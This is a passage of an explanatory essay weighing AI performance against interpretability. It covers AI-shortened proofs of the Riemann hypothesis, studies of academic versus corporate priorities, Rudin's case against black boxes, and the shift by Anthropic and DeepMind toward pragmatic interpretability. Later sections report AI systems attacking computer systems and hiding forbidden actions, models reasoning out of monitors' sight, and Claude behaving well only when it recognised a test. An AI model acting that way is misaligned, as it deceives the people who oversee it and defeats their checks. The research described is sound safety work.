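One reply to the medallists is that AI can also simplify and explain what it finds. The Riemann proof provides some evidence for this. On 25 November, five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two much shorter versions of the code:

| Version | Lines of Lean code |
|---|---|
| Original | About 17 million |
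| Readable | About 300,000 |
| Compact | About 76,000 |

Rubinstein found that the compact version proves exactly the same theorems, so much of the original was evidently unnecessary. Alpöge himself said the code was "full of garbage". Unlike in the school mathematics experiment, the rewriting made the proof easier to read without making it less correct. A model that rewrites an informal solution may introduce a mistake that nobody notices, but a computer can check a rewritten Lean proof from beginning to end. Readability therefore required extra work but no loss of performance, as in the effort claim.

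The readable version is about four times as long as the compact one, so length is no better a measure of understanding here than the number of rules in a model. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) also cautions that even a shortened computer proof is different from an argument written for mathematicians to study. (The same article corrects a widely repeated story that Claude's written explanation ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge later said this was a joke.)

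Root.cz also mentions two accounts of the proof in ordinary mathematical language, 1,687 and 1,155 pages long, that people wrote with substantial help from AI. They let a reader follow the argument step by step, but no one has reviewed either completely, and few mathematicians are likely to read that much to find the main idea. Holtz's short paper drew on both Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide, so AI's work on the proof has already helped at least one person write a more concise account.

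How well AI explains mathematics probably depends on what readers want. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, a paper from March 2026, predicts that readers will no longer have to accept phrases like "the proof is left to the reader", because a language model could fill in the missing steps on request, in one form for people and another for a computer to check. This would help readers who are stuck on a detail. Tao finds that current models are less good at choosing which details matter. They often dwell on trivial points, pass quickly over the most original part of an argument, and fail to relate a result to earlier work.

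That was his assessment in August, and he expects models to improve. Whether people can use the ideas elsewhere is a better test than the quality of the writing. On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a broader family of zeta functions, assuming three results from outside the proof. The extension shows that the method is useful beyond the original problem. Mathematicians would give stronger evidence of understanding if they could predict from the main idea which other problems the method will solve and where it will fail.

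Even a perfect explanation of the proof would do little to fulfil Fawzi's hope that mathematics would make AI models themselves more interpretable. Davies and colleagues examined their network, though only to see which inputs mattered, but the work on the Riemann hypothesis has examined the proof, not Claude. Tao notes that AI tools reveal little about how they solve problems, especially when a company keeps a model's workings secret. Claude suggested how long the chain of theta lifts should be, and mathematicians may come to understand why that length works without ever learning how Claude arrived at it.

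## What universities and companies reward

The Fields medallists accused AI companies of collecting solved problems to the detriment of insight. A similar difference in priorities might explain why the leading AI systems are so hard to understand. According to this hypothesis, the trade-off persists because the leading systems are built by companies, which value performance, rather than by universities, which value understanding.

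Each part could be false. If universities value understanding more than companies do, that should be visible in their machine-learning papers. If companies care mainly about performance, they should spend little on understanding their models unless customers or regulators insist. The last part, a claim about causes, is false if a university with a company's budget would have built systems that are just as hard to interpret, either because its researchers wanted what companies want or because nobody knows how to build an interpretable system that performs as well.

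### Who builds the leading systems

For decades, companies and universities divided the work of AI research between them, but a few companies have begun to erase that division, according to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) measured this change in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*. Modern AI needs computing power, large data sets and skilled researchers, and industry increasingly dominates all three, according to *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a summary from MIT IDE, where two of the three authors work.

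In 2004, 21% of people with new AI doctorates went to work for companies. By 2020 almost 70% did, according to beSpacific's *Risk of ‘Industrial Capture’ Looms Over AI Revolution*, which draws on the same research. An article reposted by UAEH, a Mexican university, reports that companies' models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones in 2021. According to *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), industry carries out almost all of the training runs that use the most computation. The leading developers are still companies. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a race in which the top US firms are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

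Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics are being priced out. Ahmed said many of the researchers his team spoke to had given up certain lines of work because they couldn't compete with industry's computers and engineers.

This is strong evidence about who builds the leading systems, but it doesn't measure what companies want from them. Someone who joins a company after a doctorate may work on interpretability there. Companies' priorities could also spread to universities, since papers with company involvement get about twice as many citations as others. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) finds that scientists don't sufficiently disclose conflicts of interest. It also suggests that they steer their work, consciously or not, towards what is valuable to companies, but this is an assumption. The higher citation counts could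 also reflect bigger budgets.

### What 100 highly cited papers value

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, looked for researchers' priorities in their own words. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and marked every property that a sentence presented as desirable. A sentence such as "our method is faster and more accurate", for instance, would count towards both efficiency and performance. These were the most common values:

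| Value | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation to new cases | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

Interpretability was not among the top six values. Two people marking the same paper agreed only moderately on which values it contained, but the team agreed well on the values' relative frequency, which is the relevant measure here.

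Between the two periods, the share of papers with an author at a company rose from 24% to 55%. The share with corporate ties, through either authors or funding, nearly doubled to 79%, while the share with university ties of either kind fell to 81%.

Researchers already prized performance before companies became heavily involved in the field, although the hypothesis does predict that a field with growing ties to companies will prize it. At most four of the 100 papers did not present performance as desirable. If the sample is split evenly between the two periods, about 38 of the early papers had no author at a company, and at least 34 of those presented performance as desirable.

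The later papers are hard to sort into academic and corporate work. If 79% had ties to companies and 81% to universities, at least 60% had ties to both.

The sample is biased because researchers write conference papers to win over reviewers, and the most cited papers are those that the whole field found useful. University groups that care most about understanding may publish elsewhere or be cited less. The study is therefore good evidence that academic machine learning rewards performance, but weaker evidence that individual academics value performance as much as companies do.

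### Profiting from a secret model

Rudin argues that a company might prefer a black box even when it performs no better, because a company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers had a readable model instead. COMPAS requires an expensive licence, but a court that has seen the three rules of the CORELS list can apply them for free. Rudin sees no clear way to make money from such a list.

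Rudin also argues that the companies selling these models don't necessarily suffer when a prediction is wrong. A prisoner may serve years too long because someone mistyped an entry in a complicated survey, while the company that designed the survey loses nothing. The company therefore has less reason to make the score accurate and easy to use. She sees the same problem in the agencies that rated mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis.

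During the California wildfires of 2018, Google used a proprietary model from the company BreezoMeter to report air quality. The model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when several other models rated it as dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders can't find out what went wrong. Rudin concedes that BreezoMeter might never have developed its technology if it had been forced to publish its models, so a ban on secrecy could also deprive the public of useful technology.

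Defenders of secrecy say that people would manipulate a published score. Rudin replies that a score is easy to manipulate when it is badly designed. If the only way to raise a credit score were to become more likely to repay, a lender would be happy for applicants to raise theirs.

Her argument explains why companies keep models secret better than it explains why they make them complex. COMPAS may be simple enough for people to understand if its owner published it, so the profit motive alone doesn't make a model complicated. The profit motive gives companies a reason to prefer complex models only when customers would otherwise see the model and copy it.

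The argument also depends on who is harmed by mistakes. A lender loses money when its model approves someone who defaults, so it has a strong reason to get those predictions right. It has less reason to worry about wrongly refusing an applicant, who bears much of the harm. Customers can also push companies towards or away from interpretability. Fair Isaac's clients insisted on scorecards they could read. Rudin notes that the justice system has not slowed its move towards proprietary models, despite evidence of an equally accurate alternative to COMPAS.

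### Sceptics in universities and supporters in companies

Rudin blames profit and also training, much of which universities provide. She says researchers are now trained in deep learning but not in interpretable machine learning, and that many organisations have no one who knows how to build an interpretable model.

Neel Nanda led the work on modular addition and now runs Google DeepMind's team for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work inside. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, he said that researchers across machine learning tend to ignore what happens between input and output and ask only whether the output is good. He attributed this to the field's success over the last decade. That success came from giving simple, flexible algorithms enormous amounts of data and computing power, which did not require anyone to understand the resulting networks.

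In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University (2025) says his colleagues' reactions to interpretability research range from scepticism to dismissal. Some think good performance and interpretability inherently conflict, and others regard AI as engineering and think results matter more than understanding. Potts replies that biologists study systems nobody designed, which ought to be harder than studying networks people built. He also lists cases where studying a network improved performance. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus found a better image classifier by using a new method to see what an image network responds to. Potts doesn't say where the sceptics work, but he wrote the essay for a meeting on the future of interpretability that two companies, Anthropic and Goodfire, organised.

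A well-known debate at the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) fits the hypothesis even less well. Rich Caruana and Patrice Simard, both of Microsoft, argued that interpretability is necessary in machine learning. Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University and Yann LeCun, who worked for both Facebook and New York University, argued that it is not. Four speakers are far too few to represent their employers, but if the hypothesis were right, we would expect something closer to the reverse.

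Companies may want understanding for different reasons than universities or regulators. Bhatt and colleagues found in 2020 that firms used explanations mostly to help their own engineers find faults in their models, and much less to inform the people affected by the predictions. Such a firm may spend heavily on interpretability and still give a rejected loan applicant no explanation. The finding partly supports the hypothesis that academic and corporate priorities differ, since engineers who use explanations to correct a model are using understanding to improve performance.

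Banks have other uses for interpretability. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) presents two analysts at Barclays who have developed a way to use mechanistic interpretability to monitor AI.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind change their aims

Some of the most ambitious attempts to understand language models have come from the companies that build them, often working with outsiders. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and several non-profits.

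*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers explaining their aims in 2021. They wrote that developers and users were still discovering unexpected and sometimes harmful behaviour years after a model was trained. They hoped to work backwards from a network to the procedures it follows, as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable code, so that they could explain known safety problems and perhaps anticipate new ones.

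In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) writes that the interpretability team's main project had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but that a complete account has proved difficult. Over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes models' thinking at other levels of detail.

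Lindsey says the work is urgent partly because Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable way to catch problems, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

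One of the team's newer tools translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The method starts with two copies of the model. One copy turns a list of internal numbers into a description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, so a description that leaves out something important should score poorly.

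Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to find cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. The training rewards accurate recovery of the numbers but doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic now builds monitors on such tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

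Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Nanda and seven colleagues announced it on 1 December 2025 in the post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had stopped trying to work out everything a network does and now chose problems that mattered for safety, using a test to check whether they were making progress.

Their main example came from Anthropic. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against what its developers want) had fallen to 0%. But the model had also become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well during them. Lindsey's team compared the model's internal activity on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user. Subtracting the difference while the model ran made it less likely to treat the situation as a test, and the misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of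 about 8%. The method required very little understanding of how the model works, and sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on, did no better.

The DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and regretted judging them by reconstruction, since practical tests were more informative. For example, the researchers had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know what concept they are looking for.

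### A commercial choice or a response to difficulty

Both teams say complete understanding was harder to reach than they had hoped, and people outside the companies agree. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that methods that had worked on artificially simple networks failed on real ones, and that different teams mapping the same model got different results. SAEBench, whose creators included independent researchers, had also exposed weaknesses in sparse autoencoders. This agreement makes it unlikely that the companies invented the difficulty to justify a commercial decision.

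But whether a problem is tractable depends on how long researchers have to solve it. The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives special weight to the next two to five. According to Wiblin's summary, Nanda doubts that researchers can overcome the technical and practical barriers before competition pushes companies to deploy systems as capable as people. Competition between companies therefore helps set the deadline. The deadline isn't the team's only reason, since it says it would still want quick feedback if it had twenty years. But a researcher with no deadline would have a stronger case for continuing the older project.

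Safety and commercial interest are also hard to separate at a company whose products cause problems. Anthropic has to explain incidents involving Claude to customers and the public, whatever its scientific aims. Other companies also see value in interpretability skills. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, about buying it or forming a partnership.

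The two teams stopped making a complete explanation their main goal and turned to partial explanations they could use sooner. Neither announced that it would now work on making models more capable, so none of this shows that they chose performance over understanding in the sense the hypothesis requires.

Critics think this still rewards performance indirectly. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers judge interpretability by results on practical tasks, they compare it with black-box methods that don't have to explain anything. The work that scores well will then survive, whether or not it produced any understanding. The post also objects that a tool which describes a model's activity in words can describe thoughts the model never had.

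The DeepMind team had tried to meet the first objection by choosing tasks that test understanding. In one, some researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. It is hard to do well on that test without learning something true about the model. By contrast, subtracting a direction from Claude's activity succeeded in changing the model's behaviour without explaining much about it. The objection therefore applies more to some pragmatic work than to the rest.

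Researchers' aims also don't divide neatly by employer. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, still hopes to explain networks from their weights, and OpenAI, a company, trained the weight-sparse models whose circuits people can trace. Barez and colleagues, most of them at universities, describe the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six current research directions and discuss the trade-offs between them.

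Anthropic has also slowed down for safety. Mathur reports that it moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Before using a significant new algorithm in training, it now assesses how the algorithm would affect people's ability to monitor the model. Rejecting an algorithm because it made a model harder to monitor would mean giving up performance for something close to interpretability. Anthropic has announced the policy but no such rejection so far, so there is better evidence that it will accept delays than that it will give up performance.

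### What outsiders can study

Academics can do useful work without a leading model. Wiblin notes that people can start in mechanistic interpretability with less computing power than most machine-learning research requires. The simple methods that did well in the DeepMind team's tests make this even easier. Anthropic has released the code for its translation method, with trained versions for popular open models, so university researchers can test whether the method's descriptions are true.

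Some interpretability methods still require a lot of storage and computation. To build sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, one of Google's open models, Nanda's team used 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computation as it took to train GPT-3. Few university groups could do the same, though they can study the autoencoders once a company publishes them.

Outsiders have a harder time knowing whether their findings apply to the models that matter most. Goodfire recently reported that neurons in language models are easier to interpret than people had assumed. In one test, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activity raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. Testingthewaters praises the work but points out that the leading companies keep their models' designs secret, so nobody outside them can tell whether the findings hold for those models. At least some of them probably do, unless the designs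 are very different.

The DeepMind post's advice makes the problem worse for academics. It recommends against relying on toy networks and very small language models, which outsiders can study most thoroughly, because these may have quirks that larger models lack. The post also attributes part of the success of Lindsey's team to its access to Claude. The team's members are among the first to look inside each new Claude model and can read private records of its training, so they are likely to find something interesting wherever they look. A university group without that access would have fewer discoveries to make, even if it chose its questions equally well.

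Companies have begun to give some outsiders access to their systems. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements to give four organisations, none of them universities, access to some unreleased models, training data and source code: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the access falls short of what OpenAI had promised. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months and will publish two reports, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from them. Goodfire will analyse the models' internal workings.

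The apparent split between academic and corporate priorities could result from unequal access to models rather than different values. If academics publish on small networks and companies on large ones, universities may seem to prefer elegant explanations and companies may seem to prefer useful results. Part of this difference would disappear if both groups could study the same models.

### Who chooses performance, and whether anyone has to

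The hypothesis that the trade-off reflects a split between academic and corporate priorities combines two questions. The first is who chose performance over interpretability, which can in principle be answered by looking at what decision-makers knew and what they chose. The second is whether they had to choose at all, which depends on whether an interpretable model could have performed as well, not on anyone's motives.

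A court that licenses COMPAS has chosen a black box it doesn't need, since a list of three rules does about as well. But a university group that wants a readable language model as good as the leading ones may find no method for building one, even if it values understanding above everything else. In its post, the DeepMind team said it saw no sign that inherently interpretable designs would become cheap enough for the most advanced models. Guide Labs released Steerling-8B less than three months later, but it doesn't yet prove the team wrong because it is far smaller than those models and only its last step is readable.

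Rudin has proposed two rules for black-box models. The stricter one would forbid organisations to use them for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. To soften the effect on business, she suggests paying the developers of interpretable models a lump sum and releasing their work to the public, which might attract academics and charities. She acknowledges that applying the rule too broadly could drive companies away from fields where their models would help.

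The milder rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A lender might then have to publish that its network is right 74% of the time and its best scorecard 73.5%, and the public could judge whether the extra half a percentage point was worth the loss of a readable model. The rule would work only if the lender seriously tried to build a good scorecard, because a company that wanted to keep its network could easily build a bad one. Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to discourage this. Outside researchers could test her expectation by trying to build a better scorecard, if the lender shared its data.
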